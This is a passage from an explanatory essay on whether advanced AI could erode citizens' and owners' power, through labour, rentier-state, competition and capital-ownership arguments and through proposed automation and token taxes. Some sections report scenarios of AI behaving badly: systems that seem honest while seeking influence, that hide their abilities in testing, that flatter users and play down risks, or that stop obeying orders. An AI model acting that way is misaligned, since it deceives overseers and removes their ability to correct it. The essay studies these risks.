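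Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% in European firms. If none of that gain went into wages, the labour share in a firm that started at 60% would fall to 57.7%. If such firms produced half of a country's output, the national labour share would fall by just over one percentage point. This is a rough calculation, and the true effect is probably smaller because some of the gain is likely to reach workers.

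Employment has not changed dramatically either. US unemployment is still low, and most surveyed executives see no effect on jobs. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed jobs. Irwin and colleagues cite this as a 16% rise in unemployment in exposed early-career jobs, but some of those young people may have found other work. The fall is an early sign that employers need fewer beginners in certain jobs, but governments still depend on people's work almost as much as before.

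### Soldiers, police and officials

Governments also need people to enforce their decisions, and those people can refuse. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the police to arrest the winner's supporters. If that takes 20,000 officers, most of them have to obey, and many will have relatives who voted for the other side. If AI can track the targets and 200 people can direct the machines that seize them, the president needs only the most loyal 1% of those officers.

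AI systems could refuse orders too, if their developers trained them to, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments would resist this. Refusal would no longer be an obstacle if the systems were trained to obey every order, whereas training them to refuse some orders would give their developers a share of the power.

Some historical evidence suggests that rulers' need for soldiers helped people win political rights. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for democracy, von Knebel (2026) reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers who needed millions of men to risk their lives, and everyone else to pay higher taxes, could offer the vote in return. But wars also bring down governments and move women into new jobs, so the timing alone does not show that rulers granted the vote in exchange for military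 service. New Zealand also gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them to fight.

Armies have since shrunk, which offers a better test of what happens when states need fewer soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century because trains could move and supply them. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful, and countries cut them. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, yet Americans did not lose the vote.

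So a right can outlive the need that helped create it, at least for fifty years. But during that time governments still needed workers and taxpayers, even though they needed fewer soldiers. The soldiers and police they kept were also people, who might have refused to help cancel an election.

The best-known study of AI and repression is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It compares protests in different parts of China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems, and finds that local authorities bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest. When the weather favored protest, there was less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also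 later developed more software, including for private customers, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

This is good evidence that AI can help an authoritarian government keep control. It does not show that AI can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, since China's government was authoritarian long before it had facial recognition. The study also relies on news reports of protests, and a government with tighter control may be better at keeping protests out of the news.

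Law also depends on people. A benefits official can overlook a missed deadline when the claimant was in hospital, and a judge can read a harsh law narrowly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, people will lose this discretion, and that the law may grow too complex for anyone to follow without AI. But AI could also help people use the law. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can already ask a chatbot what a lease means, though this helps only if someone who can change a decision still has to listen to the tenant.

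### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and culture are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

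An invented country shows how people could lose their hold on the state as their work is needed less. Its output is 100, and its workers earn 60. They pay 20 of that in tax, which funds the government, and keep 40. Then AI doubles output to 200 but cuts wages to 10. The government stops taxing wages and instead takes 70 from AI companies, spending 20 on itself and paying 50 to citizens.

| | Before AI | After AI |
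|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 200 |
| What people keep from wages | 40 | 10 |
| What the government pays them | 0 | 50 |
| Their total income | 40 | 60 |
| Their share of output | 40% | 30% |

People are 50% richer, although their share of the economy has fallen, and most of them would probably vote for the change. But they now rely on government payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government halved those payments, people's income would fall to 35, less than they had before AI, and the government would have 25 more to spend. People could do little to punish it by refusing to work or pay taxes.

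This is why Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution may only move the problem from the economy to the state. It would replace lost income, but citizens would then depend on the government continuing to care about them just when it has less need to. Before AI, a worker who fell out with one employer could look for another, but someone who lives on a government payment has no other source of income to turn to.

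The danger is smaller if people have income that no single office can cut off. Citizens who owned shares in many AI companies, for example, would not depend on the government's yearly budget. But a government with nothing to fear from them could still seize the shares.

Absolute disempowerment could also happen without anyone deciding to cut payments. AI companies need land and electricity, and they could outbid people for both. If incomes rose by 50% while the price of food and power doubled, people could buy a quarter less of these essentials, even as the economy boomed and entertainment became almost free. This outcome is more speculative because it requires AI to use so much land and energy that food and power prices rise sharply, and governments to let that happen.

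### What oil states suggest

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources that do not depend on its citizens' work, such as oil. Drago and Laine think governments that relied on AI for their income would behave like the worst of these states. They point to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

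Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Oil money seemed to let governments keep taxes low, spend generously to keep people content, and pay for repression. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) instead followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

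Each method can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so a researcher who compares it with Denmark may blame oil for something older. But following Saudi Arabia over time can't show it becoming much less democratic, because it was never a democracy, and oil may have kept it from becoming more democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the money reaches the government, and taxing AI heavily to support citizens would ensure that it did.

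People who are hopeful about this question usually cite Norway. All its adults could vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy with a high standard of living. In the Gulf monarchies, the rulers were already in power when the oil money arrived, and they stayed in power. The United Arab Emirates comes closest to a country that does not need its citizens' work, since foreigners make up nearly nine in ten of its residents. Its citizens live well but have little say in government. The contrast with Norway suggests that new wealth tends to preserve the institutions a country already has, which is reassuring for people who live in democracies.

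But Norway is a weak test, because about 70% of its state revenue still comes from sources other than oil. Its government needs skilled, healthy taxpayers almost as much as Denmark's does. A country where AI did nearly all the work would be in a position Norway has never been in.

Even among dictatorships, oil money has led to very different results. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle took the money. Irwin and colleagues therefore go too far when they include Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject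 poverty.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want to stay in power, so how much they spend on their people depends on what threatens them. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and had good reason to win people over. Oman's people gained because he needed their loyalty, even though he did not need their taxes. This better outcome is less comforting than it looks, because an AI-run security force could make people's loyalty unnecessary too.

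AI could weaken people's hold on the state more than oil does, or less. Oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work, and oil states still need people to run ministries and staff the police. AI might remove both that reason and that need. But oil lies under particular countries and can support a ruler however poorly the rest of the economy does. AI companies need electricity, chips and paying customers, so a government that ruined the rest of the economy might lose those companies.

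### Rivalry between states

A government might want to look after its citizens and still come under pressure not to. Dafoe argues that competition forces societies to adopt powerful technology, and this argument can also apply to how they govern themselves. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which he wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, connects the internal structure of states to competitive pressure and technology. "Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above states to protect them from each other.

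For the past two centuries, this pressure has probably favoured freedom more often than not. Von Knebel reviews evidence that democracies grow faster, choose their wars more carefully and win more of them. One study found that income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democracies. If part of this advantage came from educated workers and willing soldiers, AI could reduce it. AI could also help dictators learn the bad news that nobody dares to bring them, though this is less certain because a system trained on frightened officials' reports would learn their lies too.

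Suppose two countries are equally rich, and each one's annual growth rises by one percentage point for every 10% of output it invests in AI and industry. One invests 20% and grows 2% a year. The other spends less on its people, invests 40% and grows 4%. After 35 years the second economy is about twice as large and can afford a much larger army. Today the first country would make up some of the difference because its spending on schools and hospitals makes workers more productive, but that benefit would disappear if AI did the work.

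However, this pressure weakens as countries get richer. Suppose people now consume 40% of a country's output. If AI raised output tenfold, doubling everyone's consumption would take only 8% of the new output, so a rival that gave its people nothing would gain little advantage. Competition might therefore make governments less generous than they would like to be, but it would not force a very rich country to let its people starve. Equatorial Guinea's poverty had more to do with a ruler who had no reason to share than with foreign rivals.

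### Can votes outlast the need for workers?

An obvious objection to this argument is that pensioners mostly don't work, can't strike and won't fight, yet elected governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. People who are too ill or disabled to work also keep their votes. If governments respected the rights only of people whose work they needed, these groups would have lost theirs long ago.

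*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues more broadly that liberal institutions, meaning markets and democratic government, can cope with advanced AI. It compares today's warnings to those of Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industry, such as falling wages and growing concentrations of wealth, but wrongly concluded that they would end in crisis. Democracies responded by creating welfare states and breaking up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Nobody could have predicted these solutions in detail, and Goldstein and Salib's point is that elections and markets keep finding answers that no planner would have thought of.

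They accept that democracies may need radical changes, for example to deal with AI voters that anyone could copy. If AI systems had votes, a company that could afford a million copies could outvote a city.

The reply is that all of these protections arose while most people were needed. The workers who won the welfare state could shut down the factories. Prime Minister Earl Grey reportedly said that his reform of British elections aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution", although von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy helps governments avoid revolution by letting them make credible promises to share wealth. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less need to make such promises.

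Pensioners also live among people who work. Their children pay taxes, serve in the police and expect to grow old. A government that took the vote away from pensioners would have to rely on those same people to enforce the change. So the case of pensioners shows that a minority can keep its rights without being needed, as long as the majority is needed. No democracy has yet existed in which most citizens were not needed, so nobody knows whether votes alone would be enough to protect people's rights.

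Being needed does not guarantee people their rights either. According to figures that von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when AI had replaced very little work anywhere. Only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid breaking down. Workers and taxpayers in those countries still had economic leverage, but it often did not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore give too much weight to the economy and too little to parties, courts and the willingness of the losing side to leave office.

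Constitutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but only while people enforce them. When a president ignores a court, the outcome depends on whether officials obey the president or the court. Which jobs governments automate first could therefore matter more than how much they automate overall. If AI did most of the paid work but people still served as soldiers, police and judges, a country could remain a democracy, much like a richer and more unequal Norway. But it could lose its democracy while nearly everyone still had a job if the government automated the security forces first.

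The loss might also be hard to see from the voting figures. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a hypothetical government in which people still vote and pass budgets while AI systems effectively make the choices. The scenario is based on a simulation with assumed numbers, but ministers could drift into it as easily as the lender's credit committee did. Citizens can test for this, as the board can with its loans, by checking whether policy changes after they vote for a change.

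If people lose this leverage, they will probably find it hard to win back, because they would have to persuade a government that no longer needed them. Irwin and colleagues conclude that countries should pass new taxes on AI before governments lose their reasons to do so. The same reasoning applies to laws that require human soldiers and judges. Citizens can still demand these taxes and laws because governments depend on their work now.

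## Would the owners of AI keep power, or would it pass to the AI systems?

If citizens lose power over the state, the people who own or command AI seem likely to gain it. Some researchers think these people would eventually lose power too.

Most writers on this question agree that power could pass to AI systems if the systems had aims of their own. A shareholder's legal rights would be worth little against systems that ran the banks, factories and armies and no longer did what shareholders wanted. Writers disagree more sharply about whether competition could still leave all people without power if every AI system faithfully served its owner.

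*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) argues that making individual AI systems faithful might not be enough to keep power from passing to them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson guesses that power passing to faithful AI systems is about ten times less likely than either a few people taking nearly all power or unfaithful AI causing a catastrophe. Davidson calls these rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, but they make the most detailed case against Critch's view.

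### An economy that runs without people

Critch imagines companies buying software that recommends better business decisions. Managers soon let it run their staff, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies are faster, so they trade mainly with each other, and eventually they can together design, mine and build almost anything without outside help.

For years people enjoy cheap goods. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content, and courts see no harm because prices are low. By the time people realise what has happened, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the land and water that people need.

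Critch tells this story three times, with the same ending. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose business to countries without them. Critch calls what happens in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If Critch is right, fixing one company's AI achieves little, since another company will take its place.

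Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would stop paying them. Competition might force the company to automate everything, but it could still pay dividends. If food ran short, its owners would want it to grow food.

Critch answered that the boards would loosen their own control. Regular meetings keep an automated chief executive close to what the board wants, but they also slow it down. So each board tells it to check in less often, even though it wishes the other boards would stop doing so. The boards are competing to drop human checks, just as the lenders do. In Christiano's view, a system that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants was never aligned.

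They are partly arguing about the word "alignment", which Critch treats as a matter of degree. Small departures can add up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the board wanted, and each built on the one before, only 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. But if the board corrected the system after every 1,000 decisions, the share would never fall below 90%. So besides competition between companies, Critch's story needs AI that drifts without checks, and it needs those checks to cost too much to keep.

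### Faithful, or only good at seeming so?

AI systems could drift from their owners' goals by pursuing what people measure instead of what they want. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano points out that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, either by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Investors could own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but lose control over what happens because their AI advisers only persuade them that they are succeeding.

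Christiano also describes a faster way to lose control. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that sought influence would perform well too, because doing so would earn it more use and trust. Testing whether systems seem honest might only favour those that are best at seeming honest. Such systems could behave well for years, until people depended on them so much that they could no longer recover if the systems all failed together. For example, the systems might stop carrying out a general's orders.

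Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He says both problems would be the most important ones if people fail to align AI, so neither is evidence that owners of faithful AI would lose power.

Competition could also make AI less faithful over time, even if no developer wanted this. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI systems. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that new members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies give them different goals and limits, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers buy more of what works.

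Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. Agents with the looser limit have more options, so they will sometimes earn more. Let *p* be the share of agents with loose limits, and suppose companies copy them more often than strict ones by a fraction *s* in each generation. The share then changes by

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*)*s*/(1 + *ps*)

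This is a simple case of the Price equation, a general description of selection that Hendrycks cites. If 10% of agents have loose limits and *s* is 20%, about half will have them after 12 generations. A generation could be as short as one product update. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

But people have a lot of influence over *s*. Dogs are friendlier than wolves because people chose which ones to breed. If courts punished lawbreaking so heavily that companies copied loosely limited agents 20% less often, fewer than 1% of agents would have loose limits after the same 12 generations. Courts can only punish what they discover, though, so selection would still favour agents that are good at hiding what they do.

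Davidson doubts that slightly unfaithful AI would last long enough for people to lose power gradually. He expects companies to put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were faithful enough to try, they would make their successors more faithful. If they sabotaged the work, people would face an ordinary AI takeover instead of a gradual loss of power. He allows that the outcome could fall between these two if AI neither helps with the work nor sabotages it, or if people learn how to make AI truthful but choose not to.

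### How hard would owners have to compete?

Davidson's main argument is that if AI is faithful, the people at the top are only a few dozen politicians and company heads, mostly in the United States and China. Their AI advisers can truthfully warn them if they are about to lose control, and they have strong reason to listen. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish another for breaking a promise. Davidson finds it hard to see what would make such a small group compete until none of them had any power left.

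Whether they would agree depends on the kind of danger. Since 1945, governments have avoided nuclear war, in which each leader could expect to die. They have done much worse at cutting carbon emissions, despite clear, repeated warnings from scientists, because the harm is slow and falls mostly on other people. A gradual loss of control might look more like climate change at first, because each president or chief executive could expect to be out of office before it became serious.

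Faithful AI would help owners agree only if the owners wanted the truth. In Davidson's strongest case for the opposing view, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds more adapt their models. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, so companies sell it. People who profit from AI adopt beliefs that justify their actions, such as that AI systems deserve a share of the world's resources. The minority who still want truthful AI start fewer companies and own less and less. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected, but the scenario begins with people choosing AI that misleads them, so the AI is no longer faithful in the sense that matters.

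Ordinary people could also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He finds that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters drew attention to the idea of limiting AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence to it, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes one smooth worldwide decline less likely.

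These examples are good evidence that people would notice and object, but weaker evidence that they would win, since Jedlička himself says the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Differences between countries might not help either. If Europe restrained AI and others did not, Europe could fall behind in the way Critch describes. A government facing riots would also have another reason to automate its police.

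### What it costs to keep serving people

An AI system that serves people has to use some of its resources on them, while a system with no such duty can put everything into growth. How much this matters depends on how large that share is.

Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that people with faithful AI could use any strategy that an equally capable but unfaithful AI system could use to gain influence. If people controlled 95% of the world's computers and machines and unfaithful systems controlled 5%, both could invest in the same things, and people would still have about 95% many years later. On this assumption, owners only need faithful AI early enough to start with most of the resources, not a special strategy that favours humans.

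Spending on people would reduce their share, but perhaps slowly. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the part of its income that each side reinvests. Unfaithful systems reinvest 99%, and people spend the rest of their income on themselves:

| What people reinvest | Growth in people's wealth while their rivals' wealth grows 10,000-fold | Loss of wealth relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 31% |
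| 90% | 4,300-fold | 57% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 99% |

A very rich society could keep everyone comfortable on 5% of its income, so competition would take a long time to ruin people who spent that little. People who spent as large a share of their income as most do now would face ruin much sooner, at least relative to their rivals.

The assumption can fail in other ways. People need clean air and food, so an enemy that needs neither can threaten them without running the same risk. Some people might give their resources to AI systems whose aims they admire. And an AI that obeys its owner is limited by the owner's mistakes, which an unfaithful system can avoid. Christiano proposes addressing this last problem by giving AI broad instructions, such as to make money and make sure the owner stays in control of it. The AI can then use strategies that the owner would never have thought of. But an owner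 who can't understand those strategies has to trust the AI's judgement of what staying in control means.

The table also covers only what people consume. Critch worries more about the delay from consulting them, which becomes a problem early, when a company that skips its board meetings may win the market from one that holds them. Feeding a board member costs an automated company almost nothing compared with waiting a week for her approval. Owners can reduce the delay by checking a sample of decisions and setting general policies, as the lender could, but only if they can still understand what they are checking.

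On the evidence so far, Davidson is more convincing than Critch about perfectly faithful AI, because neither side has shown how competition would make such systems keep resources from owners who asked for them. But perfect faithfulness is a very strong assumption, and competition makes it less likely to hold by rewarding companies that release systems before they understand them. Critch's warning is more convincing for AI that is mostly faithful and that people are too rushed to check.

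### Would the owners stay rich?

Davidson also expects owners to keep receiving the income from AI. People would no longer earn wages, but if AI systems were not paid either, all income would go to the owners of capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past because equipment needed workers to use it. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more equipment, returns fell and wages rose. Robots would remove this limit because they could use the extra equipment. Wages would then shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, and those who started out rich and saved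 the most would hold a growing share of wealth.

If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would start to look like the distribution of wealth, and inequality could rise beyond anything on record. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest ever recorded for a country's incomes was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

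Trammell and Patel see a steep worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this, and they expect countries to struggle to enforce it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years, but only about seven months if automation raised returns to 100%.

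Economists questioned whether taxing capital was the right remedy for inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examined the claims that labour's share of income would fall to zero and that only a capital tax could contain inequality. Tom Holden objected that taxing capital would hurt investment in an economy that runs entirely on capital. He preferred to tax consumption because he thought what matters is how much people consume.

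Others thought Trammell and Patel had worried about the wrong problem. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises, but finds several of the premises absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital and that everyone will respect property rights, however rich the owners become. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own capital, those whose only purpose was to accumulate more would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all of it. And if AI systems ran the police and the courts, shares would be worth only as much as those systems allowed.

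Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and the ability to destroy may stay widespread. According to Mowshowitz, Kulveit replied that people would lose their share of useful force too, because AI would also be better at violence and at resisting threats. Relying on this kind of power would be dangerous even if it worked, since it requires many people to be able to do serious harm.

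### The lesson of the aristocrats

Rich classes have lost power before without anyone taking their property. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares the future owners of AI to Europe's landowning aristocrats. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats controlled the government and owned most of the capital, which new factories, canals and railways needed in large amounts. Yet within one or two centuries they had at most a little power left, and in some countries they lost it peacefully.

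Millidge thinks they lost ground because the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to new companies that they did not own. An investor can't avoid this just by buying a bit of everything, because nobody can buy into every start-up before it succeeds. Landowners also didn't know what a site was worth to a factory owner, so they charged too little rent and he kept the difference. Millidge calls this value leakage. If a fraction *f* of new value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is roughly

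share left = (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owners lose 1% of their remaining share each round, half of it is gone in about 69 rounds, and at 10% that takes about seven. Millidge thinks the real rate is probably above 50%, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The owners could still be much richer than before, because they would have a smaller share of a far larger economy.

In the discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that many individual aristocrats gained from industry. Some became industrialists themselves. That makes the aristocracy's loss of power less tragic for them, but it also helps explain the loss, since each aristocrat could benefit from changes that weakened the aristocracy as a whole.

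A more important weakness in the comparison is that aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could own factories and keep the profits. If the law doesn't let AI systems own anything, value that one owner loses goes to another person, such as the founder of a new AI company. Davidson sees no competitive reason to change this, because an owner can use AI to make money without giving it any. Millidge agrees that companies have little direct reason to build AI systems that live independently, and thinks people could stay in charge by preventing such systems. He fears that they will appear by mistake, or because companies keep giving their systems a little more freedom. The law on whether AI systems may own property could therefore matter as much as who owns the systems.

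Millidge's last reason for doubting the power of owners is that shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know and care more about each company than shareholders do. That gap would be much wider with AI managers, even if AI systems owned nothing.

### Who holds power now?

At some leading AI companies, ownership and control are already separate. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small part of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each.

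At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but doing so would not by itself remove them from their posts.

Investors can therefore own most of an AI company without being able to choose who runs it. This fits Millidge's view that owning capital brings little control, but the control has gone to a few people rather than to AI. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, yet the company's executives and board, the kind of small group Davidson has in mind, could still decide to delay its next model.

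Such structures also weaken one source of competitive pressure, because impatient shareholders cannot easily remove a company's leaders for being too cautious. But customers can still leave for a rival, and the company still has to pay for chips, so its leaders have commercial reasons not to slow down even though they are freer to do so.

A board's formal control can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal had left the board. The staff had that power because OpenAI needed their work. If AI took over most of a company's research, fewer employees could force its leaders to change course.

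Most people have little say even as investors. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Many AI start-ups are private firms.

The balance of power between companies and the state differs by country. In the United States, according to Jedlička, a handful of companies control the leading research with support from banks and government agencies, and they can influence the lawmakers who might restrain them. In China, the Communist Party's grip on the economy gives the state tighter control over how companies develop and use AI.

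American officials also have some power. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals, though it took months to stop using Claude. The dispute is weak evidence against Davidson's expectation that a few powerful people will cooperate easily, since the two sides shared a country and many aims but still fell out over two restrictions. However, neither side thought it was about to lose control to AI, the danger Davidson expects to bring leaders together.

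Leaders would have to know what their AI systems can do to see that danger coming. AI companies usually find out before governments because they train and test the models, and officials often depend on them to report the results. But if a system with aims of its own hid some of its abilities during testing, neither the company nor the government would know that they needed to stop it.

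## What could weaken the pressure?

Leaders who see a danger coming may still keep adopting AI because they expect to fall behind their rivals if they stop alone. Governments could reduce that pressure by changing what each organisation gains from adopting AI, or by binding all rivals at once. They could also limit the damage without reducing the pressure, by sharing out the income from AI or by keeping people able to make decisions.

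### Taxing automation

In the layoff trap, each firm automates too much because its rivals lose most of the sales that its layoffs destroy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would charge the firm for its rivals' losses. If each automated task destroys *l* of demand and there are *N* firms, the tax on each task is

tax = *l*(1 − 1/*N*)

For the five firms in the earlier example, where a worker costs 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, the tax would be 0.28 per automated task. Automating another task would then cost a firm 0.07 in lost sales and 0.28 in tax, together equal to the full 0.35 of lost demand. Each firm would stop automating at 35% of its tasks, the rate that maximises their joint profit.

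Applied to the same five firms, the other policies they analysed do much less:

| Policy | Rate the firms choose | Rate that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% |
| 30% tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Giving workers half of all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 50% of their wages instead of 30% | 65% | 45% |
| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% for the four, 63% for the fifth | 35% |
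| Automation tax of 0.28 per task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises each firm's sales by the same amount no matter how many workers the firm lays off, so automating one more task is as profitable as before. A tax on profits does not change the incentive either, because the level of automation that maximizes a firm's profit before tax also maximizes its profit after tax. Retraining narrows the gap, but closes it only if displaced workers recover their full wage. Unlike a basic income, payments that go only to displaced workers have the same effect as retraining.

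The voluntary agreement to hold back fails because each firm would rather let the others sign it. If four of the five firms signed, each of the four would gain 4.4% of its original wage bill, twice what it would gain with no agreement. But the fifth would gain 8.1% by staying out and only 6.1% by joining.

Firms would also resist the tax if the government kept the money, because each would be worse off than if nobody had automated. Suppose the government instead returned a fifth of the revenue to firms and gave the rest to workers, who spent half of it on the firms' product. The firms would then do as well as with no tax, and workers' total income would fall by about 17% instead of 44%.

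The most practical objection is that a tax office can't easily count automated tasks. The model assumes each automated task replaces one worker, but an AI system might draft part of every loan file without anyone losing a job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what firms buy. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that profits are easier to measure than the "pay" of an AI worker, but a tax on profits would not slow automation in this model.

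The government could also set the wrong rate. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their wages, the right tax would be only 0.08. Charging 0.28 would then cut automation to 40% when 60% was jointly best, a bigger error than having no tax. If AI produced 20% more per task than a person, the right tax would rise from 0.28 to about 0.44.

If only one country taxed automation, the work might move abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a border charge like the one some governments put on carbon, but customs officers can't see how a foreign company assessed a loan. Faivre and Cen add that firms may pass the tax on to customers or treat it as a fee and keep automating. They also note that payroll taxes already give employers a reason to replace people. A government could cut those taxes without having to measure AI use, but it would need to replace the revenue.

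### Token taxes and liability

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies already count to bill customers. A government would add a percentage to the bills of customers in its country, so moving a data centre abroad would not avoid the tax. The cloud companies that run the models would check the counts. Where they couldn't, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model or, as a last resort, send in auditors with full access to the model.

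This tax would do very little about the layoff trap, because it exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else. A lender that replaced all its loan officers with AI would pay nothing. Even without the exemption, a 10% tax on AI that costs 0.3 per task would add only 0.03, about a ninth of the tax needed in the model. It would also shrink as AI got cheaper, while the automation tax would not, because it depends on wages. The token tax makes more sense as a way to replace the revenue governments would lose if wages fell. Representative Greg Casar proposed one in May to pay for a jobs programme, according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*.

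Companies could avoid a token tax by running downloaded models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to detect this. The US government might also retaliate against the tax, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. For this reason, Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries introduce the tax as a group.

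The United States may tax data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee from January, has drafted a tax on their receipts. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Congress is more likely to remove data centres' existing tax breaks than to pass a new tax. The Senate can pass tax bills by simple majority, and Democrats will hold 56 of its 100 seats in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump could still veto a bill. Wyden's tax would also apply to all cloud computing, including services that don't replace workers.

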